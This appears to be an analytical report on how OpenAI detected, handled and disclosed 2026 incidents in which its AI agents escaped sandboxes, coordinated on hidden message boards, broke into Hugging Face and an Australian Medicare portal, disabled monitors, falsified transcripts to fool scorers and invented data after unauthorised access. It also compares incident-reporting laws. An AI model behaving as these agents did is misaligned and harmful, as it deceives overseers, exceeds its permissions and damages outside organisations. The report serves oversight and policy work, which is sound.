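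Ron Westrum's *A typology of organisational cultures* (2004) sorts organisations by how they handle information. Pathological ones punish the messenger, bureaucratic ones neglect the messenger, and generative ones train people to bring bad news. The employees' account describes neglect, which would make OpenAI bureaucratic, although that label fits poorly with its reputation for speed. Calling a culture bureaucratic because it neglects messengers also doesn't explain why it neglects them.

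Westrum's list of responses to an anomaly is more useful here. An organisation can suppress the news, isolate the person who brings it, explain it away, repair only the case at hand (a local fix), repair the problem wherever it exists (a global fix), or inquire into the cause. The repair of 5 July was a local fix. OpenAI's review of millions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack was an inquiry. OpenAI did both within two months, so it seems better to judge each response than to assign the whole organisation to one type.

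### Giving somebody the right to stop

OpenAI has a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, and it plans to expand this list into a wider protocol for misalignment, with a set response for each level of severity. The protocol will cover what employees notice as well as automated alerts, and name the teams that must take part. It will also set out who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

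On paper, this addresses the problems of late May and early July. A team that saw agents using a message board would have to report it, and an alignment specialist would be involved before anyone declared the server fixed. It would help less with doubts like those of the GPT-4o testers, because a list of behaviours cannot easily include a feeling that something is off.

Whether it would help against schedule pressure depends on who has the authority to decide, and OpenAI has not said who does. Responders who are paged can already end an experiment. On larger questions, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practices. A long, expensive pause therefore still seems to need the agreement of people who are also responsible for the release date.

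Other organisations separate the power to stop work more sharply from the power to restart it. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that on US aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck may suspend flight operations without asking first, and must do so if something looks wrong. Superiors may review the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor for being mistaken. Restarting does need approval, since whoever gives it can take time to find out what happened.

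An AI developer could copy this by letting any one responder stop a run and requiring both a security lead and an alignment lead to approve the restart. The rule would have helped on 27 June only if a responder had wanted to stop the run. On 7 July, it would have made someone responsible for asking whether the agents would try again. However, an alignment lead who refuses restarts too often will come under the same pressure as everyone else, so senior leaders need to protect the rule.

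Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected both of the October monitoring cases on the day they happened, but neither received a severity rating high enough to stop the work. Disabling a monitor does little immediate damage, so it will rate low on a scale that measures damage. A triage scale should also count how much a failure reduces the chance of catching the next one.

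*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues. Pusateri had said that the company already had such channels, and the employees who emailed executives had no trouble delivering their message, so the new process will help only if somebody has to answer the reports it receives.

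Staff also have to believe that speaking up is safe. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They published an open letter asking the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot check either side's account of the investigation. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who cannot see the evidence may become more careful about what they say, which is the effect the researchers warned about.

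### The halt of 20 September

In September 2026, a warning reached people who stopped the work. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models.

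Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives the timing of what appears to be the same incident. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. On 19 July, responders began stopping runs about five and a half hours after the alert. The two response times are not quite comparable, because the exact time the September run stopped is not public.

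Eighteen minutes is quick for a company, but an agent can do a lot in that time. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a file that caused Hugging Face's server to disclose its credentials three minutes later. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

Unlike in June, a monitor was watching the training run, and its alert went to people whose job was to respond. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also had clear reason not to treat unexpected internet access as a minor networking fault. According to Mediafax, the company had moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security infrastructure in August.

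A few days later, OpenAI also said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. DT Next reported this in the same article as the employees' complaint that executives had put release dates first. By late September, at least, staff concerns could stop a release.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the new rules. The press, politicians and competitors were watching OpenAI when it made these decisions, and an executive under that much scrutiny needs less persuading to stop. Accounts also differ on why the wider pause happened. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, which would make the network filter only part of the reason. Detection was still incomplete. A review of old records after the breach found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody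 had noticed.

A stronger test would be an ambiguous alert on an ordinary day, with a release approaching and no public attention.

OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signals, and it does not seem to have published the results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's update of 20 October covers the two monitoring cases and promises more reviews and stricter safety requirements. Mynavi News adds that the system for shutting down work that lacks adequate monitoring is still in development. Neither article describes any finding about how staff handled the signals between May and July.

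## Reporting incidents to those outside the company

Hugging Face locked the intruders out on 13 July 2026 without knowing that they were OpenAI's agents. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI made the connection a week later. An earlier report from OpenAI could have saved Hugging Face much of that work and might even have prevented the break-in. The laws then in force would probably not have required one, because most required a report only after somebody had suffered harm.

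### What outsiders could do with an early report

Organisations whose systems an agent has reached need a report most urgently. They can cancel stolen logins, close the security gap and search their records for damage, and they may have no other way of learning about the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that one of his company's intrusions "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

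After one developer reports an incident, others can check whether the same thing has happened to them. Anthropic identified break-ins by its own agents three days after OpenAI's public disclosure of 21 July, though the timing does not prove that the disclosure led to the discovery. Anthropic later searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for intrusions into Australian government websites and found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

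Regulators can compare reports from several companies, warn others at risk and, if the law allows, order a company to stop. The public mostly needs enough detail to check what a company says about itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

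Early reports also have drawbacks. A report written within hours will often be wrong about the cause, and a public one may reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. If developers forwarded every alert, officials would have to sort through as many false alarms as the developers' own staff do. A reporting law therefore has to define which events developers must report.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Their providers must report serious incidents without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

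- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's code of practice for these models sets the number of days that "without undue delay" allows and adds a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it. Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. It did not yet apply in July 2026, and an amending law has since moved the main duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

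California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of four things:

- someone gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), altering them or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury;
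- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

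New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter reporting deadline. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, before the act was amended, covered more incidents. It would have required developers to report a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

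| Duty | Who receives the report | Deadline after the developer learns of the incident | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Probably not covered |
| AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Not covered |
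| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covered |
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably covered |

The Next Web points out that the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act begin when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model behind most of the intrusion. California's SB 53 has no such condition. It also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summary could mention early signals, but the law lets the developer decide whether to include them in its assessment.

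### A stress test of reporting criteria

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether criteria of this kind catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They built a flowchart that applies eight criteria in order and ends in one of three outcomes: escalate (the incident needs international coordination), alert (other countries should at least hear of it) or discard.

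1. Causation: AI contributed to the incident.
2. Scope: no exclusion applies, such as one for military use.
3. Immediate escalation: the incident involves help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or loss of control by the developer. No harm is necessary.
4. Pattern: the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case the assessor judges them together.
5. Harm: the harm falls into a recognised category and reaches at least level 4 on a five-level scale.
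6. Spread: containing the incident requires several countries.
7. Irreversibility: permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. Near miss: a narrowly averted incident reveals a weakness that other systems share.

Gomez and colleagues then took ten incidents through the flowchart, asking at each point what evidence would have been available at the time. They also varied the details to see when the outcome changed.

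| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored espionage with AI's help; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; agents poisoning a model's training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for agents; strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent |
| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; AI in military targeting; a credible warning that nobody escalated |

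The flowchart worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, but less well for warnings. The only loss-of-control case produced just an alert, and the discarded cases include a chemical near miss and an ignored warning.

Two of the five escalations are also less well supported than they appear. Gomez and colleagues report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm met the harm criterion once the assessors grouped individual cases. But neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm, and Gomez and colleagues say their scale cannot add up harm across categories. The outcome seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement rather than the written rule.

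The same team designed the criteria and judged the results, without an independent list of correct answers. It also tested no harmless events, so the study cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would raise. The study's more useful result is a list of four design patterns that lead existing laws to miss incidents.

Developers sometimes wait for confirmed harm before reporting an incident, even when they can see a dangerous event but not its consequences. International health rules avoid this delay by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

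Another problem is judging each incident alone. During the deepfake episode, users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, but any one image might have rated only level 2 or 3. Each note that OpenAI's agents left on the package server might also have rated low on its own. EU rules require banks to assess together any computer failures that share a root cause.

Third, some rules use legal terms that nobody can measure. To apply the AI Act's fundamental-rights trigger, a developer would need to list every relevant obligation and work out what a breach of each would look like in its own data. SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties is easy to measure but very high. The bank rules lie in between, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or a failure lasting more than 24 hours.

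The last pattern is treating a continuous problem as a single event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A reporting law would be triggered constantly if any such harm counted, and never if it required one distinct event. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting abnormal changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. Such a rule could also have covered the rise in serious unauthorised messages during OpenAI's training runs, which involved no single dramatic event.

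Gomez and colleagues' account of SB 53 is right in substance but differs from the statute in some details. They cite section 1107, which is part of the law's whistleblower protections, but the duty to report uses a separate definition in the Business and Professions Code. They say that theft of model weights counts if it causes death, injury or property damage. The code's definition mentions only death and bodily injury, so the law is even narrower than they say.

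They are also right that only the deception trigger applies without confirmed harm, but they leave out its two conditions. The deception must occur outside tests designed to provoke it, and it must show materially increased risk. The threshold of 50 casualties applies to only one of the four triggers, so loss of control that injures a single person is reportable.

### The signals of 2026 under each law

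The table applies the three laws to four dates from the intrusion. New York's column assumes the RAISE Act was already in force. Article 73 is left out because it did not yet apply and covers a different kind of system.

| Signal | EU, Article 55 and the code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents reach the internet | No | No | No |
| 27 June: staff trace a port sweep to a hacking test | No | No | No |
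| 5 July: staff find an administrator-level compromise | Arguable, due by 10 July | Probably not | Probably not |
| 11 July: agents break into Hugging Face | Probably, due by 25 July | Arguable, due by 4 August | Arguable, due by 23 July |

Nothing that staff knew in May or June came close to meeting any of the triggers for reporting. Agents had crossed boundaries OpenAI had set, but nobody had died or lost property, and nobody had recognised a serious breach. Under the bill New York passed in 2025, OpenAI might at least have had to report in late May, since agents were acting on their own and the sandbox's controls had failed.

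The compromise of 5 July is the best case for an early report. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code's five-day reporting deadline would have been 10 July, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not cover an internal research model, and that the harms in the Act's definition did not include a breach of OpenAI's own server. If OpenAI had reported on the day of the deadline, the AI Office would have had one day to understand the report and warn anyone.

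The EU duty probably did apply to the break-in itself, because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. It ran fewer of the agents in the attack than the other model, but OpenAI says that agents running on it copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI made a public statement on 21 July, well within the five days counted from 20 July. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also reported to the AI Office.

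California's deception trigger is harder to apply. Agents falsified parts of their transcripts to fool OpenAI's scorer. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably does not help the company, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. The dispute would be over whether the incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". That condition is difficult to dismiss because OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

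All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that takes nine days to notice a break-in has not missed one. A shorter deadline would not have helped Hugging Face.

### The Medicare portal

An Australian case shows what can happen after a developer does notice an incident. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It got into the server without a password, read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November.

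| Period | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | At most 55 days | Nobody had noticed |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The news moved through the Australian government |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 days | The prime minister's office knew, but the public did not |

OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack. Kwon later said the company wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. That is a fair reason to wait a few days but not four weeks, because the portal was still online with a flaw that OpenAI knew about and others could have used. The portal went offline on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI documented the breach.

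The report then went to a public inbox for security tips. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the email about 36 hours later. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident low-impact and focused on fixing it. The country's AI Safety Institute heard of the incident only on 19 September, after a minister's adviser had asked whether anyone had told the institute. According to KBC, Kwon said OpenAI's staff saw the incident as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. Services Australia seems to have done the same, much as OpenAI's own responders had on 5 July.

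Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Whether Altman knew about the breach when they met is not public.

Ministers called the impact relatively minor, and HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current Australian law. The incident probably would not have met the American and European reporting triggers either, since nobody was hurt and little was damaged. But outsiders would want to hear about a precursor like this, in which an agent hacked a government server because it could not find a statistic.

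Australia now plans to require such reports. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that includes misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government has published the recommendations but not the findings behind them.

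A parliamentary committee had already written to the prime minister in October to recommend placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, including clear reporting deadlines and outside evaluators with "employee-like access". According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee also wants to stop regulators from using a company's compulsory report to penalise it, though they could still impose penalties based on their own investigations. None of this is law yet, and the government has not said how many days a company would have to report an incident.

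OpenAI says it now notifies affected parties even when it does not fully understand an incident. Kwon says the company told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

### Cruise in 2023

An incident report can be on time and still be misleading. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over.

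Cruise met regulators the next day. Its staff played them a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. Managers had intended regulators to learn of the dragging from the video. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road-safety regulator also left out the dragging.

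California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, after regulators learned details that the company had left out of its account. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete reporting, and in November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business a month later.

The regulators in this case could check Cruise's account against the street, the victim and other witnesses. A regulator who reads a report about agents in a sandbox has only what the developer provides, so the questions on the reporting form matter more. If the form had required a description of everything the system did between exceeding its limits and stopping, Cruise would have found it hard to answer with a video.

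### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI began to publish misalignment incidents regularly only after outside researchers exposed its agents' posts on the German wiki in early September. The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the episode did not clearly fit either of the relevant categories in the EU code, security breaches and serious harm. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

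The framework followed within two weeks, along with reports of six incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". In one incident, a model could not find earnings figures for a California county, tried exposed credentials without authorisation, and then invented the numbers. No law would have required OpenAI to report this, but the report is useful to other developers because the agent attempted unauthorised access and then concealed its failure in the same run.

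OpenAI aims to publish an incident within six business days when it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 when it needs a minor investigation, according to news coverage that an Australian official quoted in one of the released emails. If the longer period had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, it would have ended on 28 August. But the company decides when an incident is ready, which incidents to include and how long a larger investigation may take. The framework is voluntary, so nobody can penalise OpenAI for leaving something out.

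The email also shows that the victim may not want prompt publication. The official worried that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before the government did. The security chief of Services Australia replied that he would contact OpenAI, and later wrote that he would ask it to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A separate deadline for private notice would help by letting a developer tell the victim within a day and the public after the repair.

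### Near-miss reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and circulates what others need to know. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

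Much of this would also work for AI. A neutral body could receive reports of near misses, remove commercial details and tell other developers that, for example, agents had started using a package server as a message board. A developer that heard this in late May could have checked its own servers in June.

The protection given to pilots is harder to copy because the reporter would usually be a company. A pilot gains little from making a mistake, but a developer may have saved money by leaving out a safeguard, and full immunity would reward that. The Australian committee's proposal deals with this by protecting only the report and leaving the conduct open to investigation. A system that also accepted reports from individual employees would be closer to the aviation system, and SB 53 already protects employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

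### Monitoring from outside

Public databases collect incidents, but no one is required to report to them. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms as well as proven ones, and its entries mostly come from news coverage. Bollinger and colleagues rate such databases high on feasibility but only medium on value for detection. They examine 12 kinds of trace and give the highest marks on both counts to conversations that users publish themselves and to outputs that go far beyond what a task required. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has documented hundreds of incidents from published conversations in its Loss of Control Observatory.

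They also propose watching traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models, since an escaped agent would still need one of those providers to run its model. They want an international monitoring body that takes no industry funding and could start with philanthropic money before governments reach an agreement.

The German wiki shows that outsiders can find what agents leave on the public internet. Outsiders could not have seen the May message board, which was on a private server, and Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources cannot detect loss of control in real time. They had also not yet applied their method to a confirmed case when they published it in June. A developer that keeps quiet about an incident therefore now runs some risk of exposure if the traces are public, but almost none if they are internal.

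### The terms of METR and Redwood's investigation

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research is the closest that outsiders have come to seeing internal traces, and OpenAI set most of its terms. The company originally planned for the three researchers to spend two days on its premises at the end of July. It invited them back twice in August, after their drafts raised questions about how it had compiled the data and how complete they were. In total, the researchers had six days, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and time with OpenAI's staff. METR accepted computing credits but no payment.

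OpenAI defined the dates in scope, which excluded the training incidents of May, the later attack on its own network, its investigation and its planned fixes. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the terms. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim passages from agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the rest.

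METR partly answers the objection that a company under investigation should not choose the period covered, supply the evidence and edit the result. It states at the top of its report that the text discloses any removal by OpenAI of material important to the conclusions. In a footnote, METR admits that it depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage others from inviting investigators. It says these considerations influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims.

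The findings give this some credibility. METR reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had falsified their records, and it gave a different main motive than OpenAI's technical report did. But the statement about redactions covers only what the researchers saw, not the questions they weren't allowed to ask, such as why nobody acted on the signals of late May.

METR had asked for a fuller investigation in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data, and it expected this to take weeks or months. Because the training incidents were out of scope, the researchers could describe what the agents did in July but could not trace where the behaviour came from.

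Air accident investigators do not need the airline's permission to investigate or its approval of their report. The evaluators that the Australian committee proposes would not need a company's invitation either, but their independence would depend on whether they could publish without its consent.

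## Whether the signals could have been read at the time

Almost everyone who describes the events of May and June 2026 as warnings learned about the July attack first. OpenAI itself says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight does distort judgement, even if mentioning it can sound like an excuse, and anyone who says that OpenAI "missed" its warnings has to allow for it.

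### How knowing the outcome changes the evidence

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this distortion in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). In his first experiment, students in Israel read about 150 words on an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had occurred, which was false for three of the groups.

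Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students who had read that an outcome occurred rated it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. Those who had read that the British won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

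Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points when students had to answer as if they did not know it, and 8.7 points when they had to guess what other students had answered without knowing it. Anyone judging OpenAI's on-call staff today faces much the same task, because they know the outcome and the staff did not.

The exact numbers may not replicate. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. But researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over the past fifty years, and warning people about it does little to reduce it.

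Fischhoff took much of his inspiration from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of why the United States did not foresee the Japanese attack of December 1941. In *Hindsight bias*, he recalls her finding that hindsight led people to blame the naval commander for missing signals "buried in noise". In September 1941, for instance, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor, and American codebreakers read the message before the attack. The request now looks like preparation for a bombing raid, but Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships in other American ports. Before an event, Wohlstetter wrote, a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

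OpenAI also had to pick out warning signs from expected activity, since hacking tests are supposed to produce break-in attempts. Notes between agents might not have looked strange either. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not so surprised" by the collusion, since his site hosts spaces where people's agents coordinate through a shared message board. OpenAI describes the intrusion as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. If so, staff on call in June had no earlier known case to compare it with.

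### How much hindsight can excuse

In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds they gave it. Suppose the staff who handled the alert of 27 June could reasonably have estimated a 1% chance of serious harm. A reviewer today who doubles the odds would estimate about 2%. If the harm would have been a thousand times as bad as a needless pause, the run should have been stopped at any chance above about 0.1%, so both estimates justify stopping it.

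If hindsight multiplies small odds by $b$ and the threshold for stopping is $p^*$, hindsight changes the verdict only when the fair estimate was between about $p^*/b$ and $p^*$. For example, if the threshold is 0.1% and hindsight doubles the odds, that range is about 0.05% to 0.1%.

The true factor may be larger, because the effect was stronger for outcomes the students had rated less likely beforehand. Their ratings ranged from 6% to 44%, and July's attack would have seemed far less likely than any of those outcomes. But even if hindsight multiplied the odds by 20, that would excuse only staff who could reasonably have put the risk of continuing below one in a thousand.

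### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

Ajeya Cotra was one of the three outside investigators who examined the July transcripts. In the week they published their findings, she listed five things she had been very wrong about when she started:

- how many agents took part;
- how much forbidden messaging there was;
- why the agents attacked Hugging Face;
- how willing they were to risk their own scores to help the group;
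- how hard they worked to alter their transcripts.

Her mistake about the messaging supports OpenAI's defence. She had read press reports that agents were "leaving notes" for one another, and assumed this was a garbled description of something routine or that agents occasionally came across one another's files. The investigators then found four message boards on the package server alone, and at least two more places on the open internet where agents communicated. So even an expert who already knew about the attack had read a description of the message board and thought it was something minor. She wrote this from memory, but hindsight bias normally makes people remember being less surprised than they were, so her surprise is credible.

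However, Cotra had only news reports to go on, while OpenAI's staff had access to the server. She was surprised by the scale, organisation and motives of the July attack, but she does not say that an alert like the one in June would have looked harmless. A responder did not need to foresee 700 cooperating agents to stop a run in which agents were already using a server to reach other machines.

### What staff knew before the restart

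Before hacking tests resumed on 7 July, OpenAI staff had found disallowed internet access in late May, an alert traced to ExploitGym on 27 June and an administrator-level compromise on 5 July. The case against OpenAI rests on these findings, none of which depended on later events.

Before Pearl Harbor, American analysts had to infer a foreign government's plans from fragments, whereas OpenAI's staff were looking at events that had already happened on the company's own machines. They could search the logs, read the agents' reasoning or stop the run. They didn't need to predict what the agents would do next to see that the agents had broken the rules.

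Some of the evidence was in plain English. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI showed a slide at a security conference quoting an agent's reasoning when it found the flaw in the package server: "reader is ADMIN? We can read config/users!" The agent had discovered that its limited login gave it an administrator's powers. OpenAI dates this to 26 June, the day before the alert. But the remark may have been hard to find, because it came from one agent among a great many and no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning in these tests.

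Two employees emailed executives about poor monitoring before the attack, according to DT Next, so hindsight cannot have shaped their warning. The emails suggest that the weakness in monitoring was foreseeable, but they don't show that anyone could have read a particular signal. Outsiders also don't know how many other staff warnings were not followed by an incident.

Recognising a signal would not necessarily have prevented the attack. The Next Web used the word "prevented" in its headline, but OpenAI wrote only of an earlier response. If OpenAI had done nothing more than repair the server in May, that repair would probably have been no more effective than the one in July. According to Axios, the company believed the July repair had fixed the problem.

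### The dispute over OpenAI's postmortem

Mowshowitz cannot understand how OpenAI's staff saw agents messaging one another and let them continue, though he could understand a failure to notice. He guesses that they judged the signal by the damage so far, when it mattered because something supposedly impossible had happened. This explanation fits the advice of 27 June well, and it doesn't require anyone to have predicted what happened in July.

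OpenAI does not report that the team made any decision in late May, so he goes beyond the evidence when he says they decided not to intervene or tell anyone senior.

More broadly, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI draws its lessons too narrowly. OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Mowshowitz answers that these were connected. Companies train models to be persistent because persistence is useful, and large sets of tasks will always include some broken ones. A persistent agent with a broken task will look for help wherever it can find it. "Your alignment plan must survive continuous prosaic errors, or you have no plan," he writes. He says OpenAI's list of planned fixes is better than he expected, but worries that the company is mostly preparing for a repeat of the same incident.

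How readable the signals were depends on which explanation of the attack is right. If the attack needed a rare coincidence, a single odd event in May gave little warning of it, but if the causes were common and reinforced one another, each odd event was an example of a general problem. OpenAI later found a rise in probing in its training records, which favours the second view.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents. Responders to the June alert had a reasonable innocent explanation for the port sweep if the prompt let agents explore the surrounding network, but that explanation was weak from the start if the prompt confined them to the target program. Forlini also notes that the technical report omits the examples of agents' earlier messages that OpenAI had shown at the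 conference. Without a fuller selection, outsiders cannot judge how alarming the message board would have looked in June.

She concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. This fairly describes the July attack, but on 27 June a tool did raise an alert and people investigated it, so the failure that day was in judgement.

Most of the evidence on whether staff could have read the signals falls under OpenAI's separate review of its response, which METR's inquiry did not cover.

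### Three meanings of "missed"

Saying that OpenAI missed a signal can mean that nobody recorded it, that it was recorded but nobody understood it, or that staff understood it but did not act. In the table, a signal counts as understood if somebody recognised at the time that agents had gone beyond their limits and that the work should stop or stay stopped, even if that person did not foresee an attack on another company.

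| Signal | Most likely meaning | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April: an agent writes a file to the package server | Recorded, not understood | High | OpenAI may not have reported every sighting |
| 12 May: an agent leaves the first note | Recorded, not understood | High | The same |
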